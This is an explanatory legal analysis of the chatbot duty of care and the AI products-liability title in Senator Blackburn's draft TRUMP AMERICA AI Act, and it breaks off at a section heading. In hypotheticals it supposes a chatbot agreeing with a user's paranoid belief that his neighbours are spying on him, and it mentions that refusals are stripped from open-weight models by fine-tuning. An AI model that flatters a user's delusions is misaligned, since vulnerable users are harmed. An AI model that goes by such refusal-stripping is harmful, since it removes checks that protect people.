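# The duty of care and products-liability rules in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft

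## The draft bill and the liability law it builds on

The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* is a draft federal law on artificial intelligence that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican U.S. senator from Tennessee, released on 18 March 2026. Its name is an acronym of a full name that begins "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance" and ends "Across American Industry Act". The draft has 291 pages and seventeen mostly unrelated titles. They cover layoffs, data-center electricity bills, copyright, digital copies of singers' voices, and the political neutrality of the language models that federal agencies buy.

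Two of the titles deal more narrowly with who is liable when an AI system hurts somebody. Title I places a duty of reasonable care on developers of AI chatbots (the chatbot duty). Title VII (the products-liability title) creates a federal right to sue over harm from any kind of AI system, modeled on existing law for defective products such as cars and toasters.

### From an executive order to a text

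The law firm Alston & Bird dates the executive order behind the draft to 11 December 2025. In it, President Trump directed advisers to propose a uniform federal framework for AI that would displace conflicting state laws, as Axios reported in *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*. The order also called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, so the president needed Congress to set a national standard.

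On 19 December, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced a section-by-section summary of the Act in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Blackburn said that she looked forward to introducing the bill "in the new year". She had fought a moratorium on state AI laws that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried and failed to pass. She objected to limiting the states before any federal law replaced their laws, which she calls "AI amnesty". Her draft is an alternative that would create a single federal rulebook with duties in it.

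The March text was tougher on the industry than the December announcement. It would repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others, which Blackburn had proposed to reform in December. The December release listed a duty of care that required AI developers to conduct regular risk assessments. The March text drops that requirement from the chatbot duty and has a federal agency write minimum safeguards instead. The December release did not mention products liability. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists it under the heading "Protecting Children", although neither liability title is limited to children.

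Despite the draft's name, it is hard to tell how far it is the president's bill, so it is safest to read it as Blackburn's proposal to him. On the day of the release, Blackburn told a Commerce Committee hearing that "the president asked me to take a shot at drafting this" as a guideline for where to start the discussion. A source told Axios that she had been working on it with the White House. But a White House spokesperson did not directly address the proposal when Roll Call asked for comment, and the administration later published its own framework. The law firm Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, found that Blackburn's draft would generally codify White House policy but diverges from it in several important ways.

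### Where the draft stands in December 2026

A bill formally exists in the Senate once a senator introduces it, after which it gets a number and goes to a committee. Before that, a senator may circulate a discussion draft to collect comments and supporters, but the draft has no legal standing. The first page of Blackburn's draft leaves the bill number and committee blank. It also has the stock line "Mrs. BLACKBURN introduced the following bill", which Senate drafting templates include from the start. That line may be why some readers thought the bill had been introduced. Blackburn did not introduce the Act on 18 March, although the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that she "introduced" it that day in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). Roll Call reported at the time that the text still awaited introduction and that several committees might claim it.

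It seems that she never introduced it later either, or published a revised version, though the evidence is mostly a lack of any record that she did. On 27 April Blackburn (2026), in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, still called it a discussion draft and announced supporters, including the Recording Industry Association of America and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In June the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, did not include it among the bills on developers and deployers. By September the Senate's attention had moved to a different text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described talks between Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care for catastrophic risks.

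Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and she won in November. She will have to resign from the Senate to take office, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Davis (2026), in *Tennessee elects first female governor*, put her margin at 2.5 points, the closest in Tennessee in 130 years.

The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The draft cannot lapse because it has not been introduced. Another senator could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but Blackburn will have left the Senate for Nashville.

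The draft's parts may have better prospects than the whole. Blackburn assembled much of it from bills that she and her colleagues had already written, and each liability title is based on one of them. Those colleagues can reintroduce their own bills whatever happens to hers.

### Two liability titles with different parents

Title I is a single section of seven pages. It requires each developer of an AI chatbot to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating it, so as to prevent and mitigate harms to users. The duty covers a harm if a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the developer could reasonably have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development and operation contributed to it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, writes rules on minimum safeguards and enforces the duty. State attorneys general can also sue, but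 Title I gives injured users no right to do so.

The wording of the chatbot duty in Title I follows the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill Blackburn sponsored to make online platforms responsible for preventing harms to minors. The draft also includes that bill as part of Title IV. According to a summary from Blackburn's office, the bill requires platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in certain design features to "prevent and mitigate" harm to minors, and the chatbot duty uses both phrases. On page 9, the draft lets a state attorney general sue when a "covered platform" has violated Title I. That is the children's bill's term for the services it regulates, but neither Title I nor the draft's general definitions explain it, and everywhere else in Title I the duty falls on a chatbot's developer. Most likely, someone copied the enforcement clause from the children's bill and forgot to change the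 term.

Title VII builds on a bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. Steptoe lists it as S.2937, and it had not moved past introduction by June 2026. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes a bill that matches Title VII almost section for section. A developer is liable on any of four grounds: a careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer, roughly whoever puts the system to use, is liable in narrower circumstances. The bill voids certain contract terms that waive these rights. The federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals can all sue in federal court.

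Blackburn's draft even keeps the 2025 bill's short title, so Title VII is also officially called the "AI LEAD Act". From here on, that name refers only to the 2025 bill.

Title VII changes some of the AI LEAD Act's terms. The AI LEAD Act defined an AI system broadly, covering any software that makes or facilitates predictions or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods". Title VII uses the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress enacted in 2020. The Durbin-Hawley bill also expressly let states keep stronger protections of the same kind, and Title VII has no such provision. Their bill would have applied to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury. Title VII has no equivalent clause, so it follows the draft's general rule and takes effect 180 days after enactment.

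Readers of press coverage can easily confuse Title I with Title VII. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, adds to the confusion by describing Title I as a duty on "AI developers" with respect to "AI platforms". The statutory text binds only chatbot developers. A company that makes software for reading X-rays therefore has no duty under Title I, but a patient whose tumor the software missed could sue the company under Title VII.

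### The law of injuries, with a coffee pot

Tort law lets an injured person recover money from whoever wronged them, and products liability is the part of it that deals with things people make and sell. In the United States both are mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. The draft would add a federal layer on top, largely borrowing existing legal terms. In her April article, Blackburn listed a coffee pot among the everyday purchases whose makers have a duty of care, and complained that technology companies alone escape it. Suppose the handle of a glass coffee pot comes off while its owner is pouring, and the coffee scalds her.

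Her most familiar claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. She has to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt for an ordinary user of the pot. She also has to show that the maker breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done. For example, it may never have checked whether the glue on the handle survives a dishwasher, though any competent glassware maker would have. Finally, she has to show that the breach caused her a harm the law compensates, such as her burns.

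Many claims fail on causation, which involves two separate questions. The first is factual, and asks whether the accident would have happened anyway. If the owner had cracked the handle with a hammer the week before, the missing dishwasher test may have made no difference. The second, which lawyers call proximate cause, is whether the breach and the harm are connected closely enough for the law to attach liability. A scald is the injury that makes a loose handle dangerous. A neighbor who hears the scream and falls off a ladder has a much weaker case against the company, even though the same bad glue led to both accidents. Title VII uses the term "proximate cause" throughout, while Title I uses "contributing factors", which looks easier to satisfy.

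Under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm that its defective product causes, however careful it was. Suppose the company tested its glue thoroughly and inspected every unit, but one pot still left the factory with an air bubble under the handle. A negligence claim would probably fail because nobody did anything unreasonable, but a strict-liability claim could succeed. The usual justification is that the maker can spread the cost of rare accidents across the price of every pot, while the injured person cannot, and that customers have no way to find out what happened inside the factory. The owner must still prove that the pot was defective, which takes more than showing that hot coffee can burn, and that the defect caused her injury.

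Products can be defective in three ways, and the pot can illustrate each of them:

- The air bubble is a manufacturing defect. One unit departs from its intended design, and the others are fine.
- If every pot in the line has a handle that glue alone holds in place, and the glue softens in ordinary use, the fault is in the design. The usual way to prove it is to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as a metal band around the neck for a few cents more, that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk.
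- Suppose instead that the pot is well made and sensibly designed, but the glass can shatter if someone rinses it in cold water straight off the heat. Selling it without telling buyers so is a warning defect.

Courts apply fully strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, many courts ask what a reasonable maker would have done, which is close to a negligence test, whatever the claim is called.

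Express warranty differs somewhat from the other claims because it rests on a promise. If the pot's box is labeled "dishwasher safe" and the handle comes off in the dishwasher, the maker has broken that promise. The owner must show that the maker made the statement, that the pot failed to live up to it, and that the failure caused her injury. She does not need to show that the maker was careless or that a better handle was possible.

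The four grounds in Title VII come from this body of law. Careless design and careless failure to warn are negligence claims, the broken promise is express warranty, and the unreasonably dangerous condition is strict liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. The draft's strict-liability provision takes the phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" from the 1965 Restatement. Its design provision tracks the 1998 Restatement, which made a reasonable alternative design the center of the test. The two Restatements differ over how a claimant proves a bad design, and the drafters put pieces of both into one section.

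Title VII has detailed rules on design and warnings but never uses the familiar term "manufacturing defect." This may be because the category fits software poorly. Copies of a program are normally identical, so it is seldom the case that one is defective and the rest are not. The closest equivalent to a manufacturing defect would be a corrupted copy, and the strict-liability ground looks broad enough to cover that.

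Whether this law applies to software at all is disputed. Courts developed it for tangible goods and have generally not applied it to services, ideas or information, and a computer program can resemble all of these. Those who would include software argue that a company designs a program once and distributes it to millions of strangers, as it would a coffee pot, so the reasons for holding a manufacturer responsible apply equally well. Title VII settles the question for its own claims by defining the "covered product" on which they all depend as an artificial intelligence system.

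## Deciding who is a developer and who is a deployer

When an AI system injures someone, the company that built it (the developer) and the company that put it to use (the deployer) can each blame the other. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that current law has few precedents for choosing between them. Under Blackburn's draft, the developer would usually pay.

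Many summaries suggest that the draft puts a single duty of care on both developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) lists "a duty of care on AI developers and deployers" among its highlights, although the body of the alert separates the two titles. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* extends the duty to AI developers in general and describes "shared liability" with deployers. The trade publication MeriTalk described the chatbot duty correctly but reported that developers and deployers would both be responsible for harm from their systems. Fox Rothschild separated the two titles.

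Deployers do not owe the chatbot duty. Of the two titles, only Title VII has rules for deployers, and it gives them no general duty of care. If a hospital's doctors stop checking an AI system's X-ray readings and a patient's tumor goes untreated, the hospital may well be negligent under state law. But the hospital has neither changed the software nor deliberately misused it, so a Title VII claim would normally be against the software's developer.

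### Chatbot developers under Title I

The draft defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as a program that produces new content or responses that its developer or operator did not fully determine in advance. The program must also accept open-ended input, in ordinary language or in several media, and adapt its output to the context. ChatGPT plainly qualifies. An image generator that takes typed requests probably does too, though few people would call it a chatbot. A bot that picks from a list of prewritten answers does not qualify.

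The definition excludes a narrow tool only if it meets two conditions. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", and it must be unable to respond on a range of topics outside a narrow specified purpose. The draft does not explain "contextualized replies", which sound much like the "context-responsive output" that makes a program a chatbot. Whether a tool is excluded therefore depends mostly on the narrow-purpose condition.

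An airline's bot that can discuss only baggage would probably qualify for the exclusion. But a company can build such a bot by instructing a general-purpose model to stay on that subject. If a passenger can get it to write a poem, it is arguably able to respond outside its purpose, and the exclusion would not apply. Much would depend on whether "unable" means technically incapable or merely instructed to refuse.

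Title I does not define "developer". Title VII does, but its definitions begin "In this title", so they do not apply to Title I. The missing definition matters when two companies contribute to one chatbot. Suppose a startup builds a companion app on a model rented from a large AI lab. The startup designed the app and its persona, so it is a developer on any reading. The lab trained the model that generates every word, but may never have seen the app. Since the draft defines a chatbot as a service or application, and a model on its own is neither, the startup is the safer choice for developer. A court could still find that the lab is a developer too, especially if the harm came from the way it trained the model.

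A company that only runs somebody else's chatbot is probably outside the chatbot duty. The duty covers a chatbot's "operation", but only the developer owes it. The drafters knew how to write a broader rule, because Title V, which requires age checks for chatbots, applies to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" one. A furniture store with a rented chatbot on its website would have to verify its customers' ages under Title V, but the bot's developer would owe the chatbot duty.

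Title I also sets no minimum size for developers or deployers. The draft's general definitions include a "covered entity" that meets thresholds set by the Federal Trade Commission, such as annual revenue above $500 million, but Title I does not use the term. A student who publishes a chatbot owes reasonable care just as Google does, though what counts as reasonable may differ.

### Systems, developers and deployers in Title VII

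Title VII's heading refers to "advanced" products, but its definitions contain no test of size or ability, so a small program that ranks job applicants could fall under it. Title VI, on federal testing of powerful models, applies only to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Title VII borrows a 2020 definition of AI that is now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. The definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and so influences a real or virtual environment. Such systems use inputs to perceive their environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

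The broader definition in the AI LEAD Act also covered software that pursues "machine-defined" objectives or relies on fixed computational methods. The 2025 bill would probably have covered a spreadsheet that scores loan applicants with a formula an analyst wrote years ago, since a static formula that helps a banker decide was enough. Under Title VII, the bank could argue that the spreadsheet perceives nothing and builds no model. The developer of an autonomous agent that chooses its own intermediate goals might argue instead that no human defined them, but that argument looks weak as long as a person set the overall task.

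Title VII defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for personal use, commercial use or use by someone else. Because the definition includes owners, an investment firm that buys a failed startup's AI software becomes a developer even if nobody at the firm can program. This matters most for strict liability, where the firm could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

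Read literally, "owns" also covers a family with an AI-equipped robot vacuum, since Title VII includes AI built into hardware. A court would almost certainly read the word to mean owning the rights to a system rather than a copy of it, because otherwise nearly every buyer would be a developer and the separate rules for deployers would have little effect.

The definition of a deployer is even broader. Under Title VII, a deployer is anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system, including for personal use, so a man who asks a chatbot to draft his wedding speech is a deployer. A city government that uses an AI system is also a deployer, because the draft's definition of a person includes government entities. A company can be both a developer and a deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT. In policy debates, the word usually has a narrower meaning: a business that offers an AI model to others.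 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), for example, describe a deployer as someone who takes a finished model and makes it accessible to end users.

Being a deployer would make little practical difference to most personal users, since ordinary use is not a ground for liability. But if a user clones a neighbor's voice to defraud the neighbor's mother, the mother might be able to sue that user as a deployer under Title VII for misusing the tool.

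### Changing the system or misusing it

Section 712 makes a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses one. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated when the system left its control. If a bank bought a system that detects stolen credit cards and secretly retrained it to decide who gets a mortgage, that would very likely be a substantial modification.

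Changes that only reduce risk do not count, so that deployers can make systems safer without inheriting the developer's liability. But the drafting is a little careless, because it exempts changes that reduce "a new or additional risk", and a deployer who adds a safety filter is usually reducing a risk the system already had.

Section 712 also does not require any link between the modification and the harm, and neither does the rest of Title VII. The bank might therefore be liable for a flaw that its retraining did not affect. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, has a comparable rule for shops and other sellers in *Tenn. Code Ann. § 29-28-106* (2026), but it allows a suit against a seller that altered a product only if the alteration was "a substantial factor in causing the harm".

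Under the literal text of this provision in Durbin and Hawley's bill, a modifying deployer is "deemed to be liable", but the senators summarize it more mildly, writing that such a deployer "shall be treated as a developer". Under their summary, the claimant must still prove one of the four grounds, such as a careless design, against the bank. Courts would probably prefer this reading to the literal one.

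The original developer may still be liable after a deployer modifies its system. Section 711(d)(2) protects the developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", so if a flaw in the original system contributed even slightly, the developer stays strictly liable alongside the deployer. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* omits "solely", the most important word, when describing the identical clause in the 2025 bill. The clause applies only to strict liability, so against a claim of careless design, the developer would have to argue that its own mistake was not a proximate cause of the harm.

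Misuse is harder to prove against a deployer. The deployer must have intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use, so carelessness is not enough. The misuse must also be "the proximate cause" of the harm, whereas the grounds for suing a developer require only "a proximate cause". A deployer's lawyer would argue that the difference is deliberate, and that a deployer whose misuse was one of several causes is not liable.

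A use that the developer intended is neither misuse nor modification. If the developer specified no intended use, a court infers one from the target market and the manner of distribution. Developers therefore have a reason to define intended use narrowly in writing. For example, a company might sell a chatbot to clinics under terms that rule out medical advice. If something goes wrong, the company would point to the terms, and the clinic would reply that the sales pitch shows what the company intended. The clinic has a fair argument, because Title VII does not make the written statement conclusive.

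### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Many users then fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. Title VII does not exempt developers who give their models away. Its tests refer to "sale or distribution", which includes free downloads.

Suppose a housing charity downloads such a model and fine-tunes it to answer tenants' legal questions. If the license permits modification, the developer has authorized the change, so it is not a substantial modification. The charity does not take on the developer's liability by modifying the model, and the developer can still be sued over a model it no longer controls.

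A change that the license forbids is a harder case. Somebody might, for example, fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer did not authorize this but may well have anticipated it, since removing refusals from open-weight models is a well-known practice. A change that the developer reasonably anticipated is not a substantial modification, even if the license prohibits it. Oddly, the better known a form of tampering becomes, the harder it is to hold the tamperer liable under this test.

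The developer could argue that it anticipated tampering in general but not this particular version. Title VII does not specify how precisely a developer must anticipate the tampering. But "reasonably anticipated" sounds like an objective standard, and a developer who publishes weights knowing what people do with them would struggle to rebut the argument that it should have anticipated this version. The tamperer could still be liable for intentional misuse.

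Title VII's definition of "design" may also make the fine-tuner a developer. It expressly includes "fine-tuning the covered product", and anyone who designs an AI system is a developer. On this reading the housing charity is a developer, whatever the original developer authorized or anticipated. That would make sense where the fine-tuning itself caused the harm, because the charity chose the examples. But every small business that trains a model on its old emails would also be a developer, and the test for substantial modification would matter much less. The text supports both readings, and it is hard to predict which one a court would choose.

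Control over the model is a reason to treat the fine-tuner as a developer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights and can retrain them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that only developers can fix a dangerous model, because deployers have no access to its training data or weights. This is usually right about a model that a company rents over the internet, but it is wrong about open-weight models.

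Developers might respond by tightening their licenses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), on the European Union's AI Act, suggests contract terms such as limits on the kinds of fine-tuning a licensee may do, but warns that these could pose risks for open-source models. Title VII creates a similar tension, because a permissive license authorizes nearly everything and leaves the liability with the original developer. A restrictive license makes the model less open and may still leave the developer liable if it anticipated the forbidden change.

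### Standing in for a missing developer

Most business deployers license an AI system and use it as its developer intended. Section 712(c) protects them from liability "solely by reason of ownership or use". This protection is subject to section 732, which contains the draft's harshest rule for deployers.

If the developer is not a party to the case because it is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach, a court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. The section-by-section summary from Blackburn's office omits this rule and mentions only modification and misuse, so a business that relied on it would underestimate its risk.

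The idea has precedents. Jamie Lanphear, a product-liability lawyer at Reed Smith, sees the same rule in the 2025 bill as following a European trend of extending liability along the supply chain. The Tennessee Code also allows suits against a seller when a court has declared the manufacturer insolvent or when nobody can serve it with court papers. But a seller distributes products as a business, and can choose its suppliers and buy insurance. Title VII puts users in the seller's position. If an AI-guided lawnmower from a bankrupt company injures a neighbor, the homeowner is a deployer, and nothing in section 732 limits the rule to businesses.

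The court must dismiss a deployer from the case on request if the deployer has not modified or misused the system and the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can satisfy "any likely judgment". National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the developer as having to be "available, solvent, and subject to the court's jurisdiction", but the ability to satisfy any likely judgment is a stricter test than solvency. A young company can be solvent and still be unable to pay $10 million, so a judge would have to estimate the size of the award before dismissing the deployer.

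The rules for dismissing a deployer and for making it stand in for the developer leave a gap. If the claimant sues both companies and the developer turns out to be nearly broke, the deployer cannot be dismissed, because the developer cannot pay. But section 732 transfers the developer's liability to the deployer only when the developer "is not a party", and here it is one. The claimant might have to drop the developer from the case to collect from the deployer, and the deployer would surely object.

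The problem is worse when there are several developers. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third build the application, and all three could be developers. Section 732 always refers to "the developer" in the singular, so it is unclear whether the deployer may leave the case if the application's builder is solvent but the company that trained the model is not.

A deployer that pays in the developer's place can seek indemnity (reimbursement) from the developer, including for its legal costs. But this right arises only when the developer is insolvent or out of reach, which is when the deployer is least likely to collect. Lanphear describes it as indemnity "if feasible".

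Developers may also try to shift the cost of liability to deployers by contract. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group promoting its own strict-liability bill, claims that leading AI companies already use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. Section 721 would make a term unenforceable if it waives a deployer's rights or "unreasonably limits liability". A $100 cap on what the developer owes would presumably fail. It is less clear whether a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer for any judgment would also fail, because such a promise leaves the victim's rights untouched and only changes who ultimately bears the loss. If courts enforced these promises, a small deployer could pay for a solvent developer's design mistakes.

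### Foreign developers

Foreign developers are the most likely to be beyond the reach of U.S. courts. Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to designate an agent for service of process, a person who accepts court papers on its behalf. The developer would file the designation with the U.S. attorney general, along with the agent's written acceptance and both parties' names and addresses, and would report any change within 15 days. The attorney general would keep a public registry of agents.

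The agent must be a "permanent resident of the United States". In immigration law that phrase describes a noncitizen with a green card, but the drafters presumably did not mean to exclude citizens.

A foreign developer without an agent may not "deploy" any AI system in the United States, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop it, but these provisions do not include a fine. Title VII does not define "deploy". Title VI defines it to include releasing an open-source system, but that definition applies only within Title VI. A university laboratory in Zurich that posts a model's weights online has arguably made the model available to Americans and so needs an agent, though it is unclear how an American court would stop the downloads.

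A designated agent gives a claimant someone to serve with court papers but does not guarantee payment, and Title VII does not treat the designation as consent to an American court's jurisdiction. If the developer successfully contests jurisdiction, or ignores the case and has no assets in the country, the claimant will turn to the American deployer. A company choosing between a free foreign model and a paid one from a large American developer would have to weigh this risk against the money it would save.

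### Splitting a $10 million loss

Sometimes the developer and the deployer are both at fault. Suppose a wine collector keeps $10 million of wine in a warehouse. The warehouse company controls the cooling with an AI system built for frozen food, which it has converted to wine storage in a way the developer neither authorized nor anticipated. During the conversion, the company disconnected an alarm. One hot weekend, a sensor fails. The developer had carelessly designed the system to treat a silent sensor as a normal reading, so the cooling stays off. The disconnected alarm doesn't sound, and the wine is ruined. A jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the warehouse company.

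If both companies are solvent, the developer would normally pay $7 million and the warehouse $3 million. The warehouse cannot ask for dismissal, because it substantially modified the system.

Now suppose the developer went bankrupt before the collector sued, and is not a party. The warehouse owes $3 million for its own fault and may also have to stand in for the developer and pay the other $7 million. It can then seek indemnity, but only for that $7 million. If the developer's creditors receive five cents on the dollar, the warehouse gets back $350,000 and bears $9.65 million of the loss. A blameless warehouse could have faced the same $10 million bill, because it would have stood in for a developer that was wholly at fault.

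When both companies contributed to the harm, section 732(c) makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its conduct caused. This wording is hard to interpret because it names joint and several liability but seems to describe several-only liability, under which each defendant owes just its own share. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that joint and several liability makes each defendant liable for the entire harm, though the claimant cannot recover more than the total. The law firm Kennedys warns that many defendants in American accident cases wrongly expect to owe only their share and then discover that they owe the full judgment.

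| How a court reads section 732 | Developer solvent | Developer insolvent and not a party |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its share, and the court does not make the warehouse stand in | Developer pays $7 million, warehouse $3 million | Warehouse pays $3 million, collector loses $7 million |
| Each company owes only its share, but the warehouse stands in for a missing developer | Developer pays $7 million, warehouse $3 million | Warehouse pays $10 million and can claim $7 million from the developer |
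| Each company owes the whole loss | Collector can recover the $10 million from either | Warehouse pays $10 million |

The collector has a clever argument for recovering the whole amount. The jury divided the fault, but section 732(c) refers to the harm that each company caused. The wine would have survived if either the developer had designed the system properly or the warehouse had left the alarm connected. Each company therefore caused all of the harm, and its "portion" is $10 million. Under this reading, every word in the clause has an effect. Durbin and Hawley's summary also supports the collector, since it describes the two companies as jointly and severally liable and does not mention portions.

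The warehouse would point to the indemnity provision, which refers to a deployer "at fault for a portion of the harm" and limits reimbursement to the part attributable to the developer. This wording suggests that each party is liable only for its own share. The warehouse could add that Title VII gives a deployer an express right to reimbursement only when it has stood in for a missing developer. If the collector took all $10 million from the warehouse while the developer was solvent, the warehouse might have no way to recover the developer's $7 million. A right of contribution lets one wrongdoer recover part of a payment from another, but in 1981 the Supreme Court twice refused to add that right to federal statutes that lacked it. It would be strange for the drafters to protect the warehouse when the developer is bankrupt but not when it can pay.

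The warehouse's reading is probably closer to what the drafters meant, but the collector's fits the text at least as well. The choice would matter a great deal if the developer were solvent throughout the trial but became insolvent before paying. The rule on standing in might not apply, because the developer had been a party. If it didn't, the collector would lose $7 million under the share rule, while the warehouse would lose that amount under true joint and several liability.

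## Judging whether a chatbot developer took reasonable care

Once a company counts as a chatbot's developer, a case under Title I depends on whether it took reasonable care. Section 101(a) of the draft states the whole duty in one sentence and gives no examples.

A company can take reasonable care without preventing every harm. Some courts decide what a reasonably careful company would have done by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a companion app could refer suicidal users to a crisis line for $200,000 a year, and the referrals would have a one-in-ten chance each year of preventing a death. If a court values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure that federal transport regulators use, the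 referrals are worth $1.3 million a year and omitting them is careless. Reasonable care would not require the company to spend $50 million on staff to read every conversation if they prevented no more deaths than the referrals did. Nobody knows the real numbers this precisely, and the burden includes lost privacy as well as money, but the formula shows why a company would struggle to justify omitting a cheap safeguard.

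### What the duty covers

The duty covers a chatbot's "operation" as well as its design and development, so it continues after release. Unlike the maker of a coffee pot, who has no contact with the product after selling it, a chatbot's developer usually runs the chatbot, stores the conversations and can change its behavior quickly.

Read literally, the draft's duty of care covers a harm only if the chatbot's design, development "and" operation all contributed to it. A developer whose chatbot was well designed but badly monitored could argue that the duty doesn't apply because only the operation was at fault. A court would probably treat the three words as a single description of making and running a chatbot, since the literal reading would excuse developers who were careless at only one stage.

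The duty also covers harms to which these activities "were contributing factors". Because the past tense suggests that the harm has already happened, a developer could argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must find an injured user before it can sue. The FTC would answer that a duty to "prevent" harm is not much use if nobody can enforce it until harm has occurred. The FTC has the better argument, but clearer drafting could have avoided the dispute.

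Title I covers only harm to users. If a chatbot encourages a man's belief that his brother is poisoning him, and the man attacks his brother, Title I may cover the man's breakdown but not the brother's injuries. This limit is odd because companies already intervene most forcefully over harm to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that human reviewers examine conversations in which a user plans to hurt someone else and may refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company may cut off users who plan violence.

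Title I does not define "harm". Title VII's definition, which ranges from physical injury to damaged reputations, applies only within that title. Death and injury are surely harms under Title I, and severe mental illness probably is too. It is much less clear whether the word covers a tenant losing a deposit after bad legal advice, or a widower coming to prefer his chatbot to his friends. The section-by-section summary that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in December 2025 named psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. The FTC could cite that list as evidence of what the drafters meant, and a developer could reply that the drafters took it out.

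Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on what the developer was in a position to know. A company with millions of transcripts and a safety team should foresee more than a student whose chatbot has fifty users. For either developer, a harm can be foreseeable even if the exact chain of events was not.

Title I requires a weaker link between the chatbot and the harm than Title VII does. Suppose a man loses his job, stops taking his medication, and then spends two weeks talking to a chatbot that agrees his neighbors are spying on him. He ends up in the hospital. Under Title VII's proximate-cause test, the developer would argue that the missed medication brought on the crisis and that the chatbot's role was too remote. Under Title I, the chatbot need only have been a "contributing factor". Courts that apply federal whistleblower laws read this phrase to mean anything that, alone or with other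 factors, tends to affect the outcome in any way. Courts might read it more narrowly outside employment law. Even on the broad reading, the FTC would have to prove that the developer was careless.

### A more precise duty for online platforms

Section 412, the Kids Online Safety Act's version of the duty, applies to social networks, online games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are likely to use. It has limits that Title I lacks.

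| | Chatbot duty (section 101) | Platform duty (section 412) |
|---|---|---|
| People it protects | Users of any age | Minors under 17 |
| What the company must take care over | Design, development and operation | Features that increase minors' use, such as infinite scrolling and notifications |
| Harms | Undefined | A list that includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, sexual exploitation and drug sales |
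| Deliberate requests | No exception | Platforms need not stop minors from searching for or requesting content |
| Viewpoint | No limit on enforcement | Government may not enforce the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints |

The harms are defined fairly strictly. Depression and anxiety, for example, count only if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use. The largest social platforms would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit, which Title I does not require of chatbot developers.

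An exception for deliberate requests would matter a lot for chatbots. A novelist writing a murder scene may ask how a poison works, and a nurse may ask which doses are fatal. Title I leaves the developer to judge whether answering is reasonable, and a nervous developer may refuse both. But copying the exception from section 412 would have undone most of the chatbot duty, because nearly everything a chatbot writes is a reply to a request. A narrower exception, perhaps for facts found in any library, might have worked.

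Without the clause on viewpoints, the FTC could try to treat a chatbot's answers on a disputed subject, such as gender transition, as harmful to users. That would invite a First Amendment challenge.

### The safeguards the FTC would write

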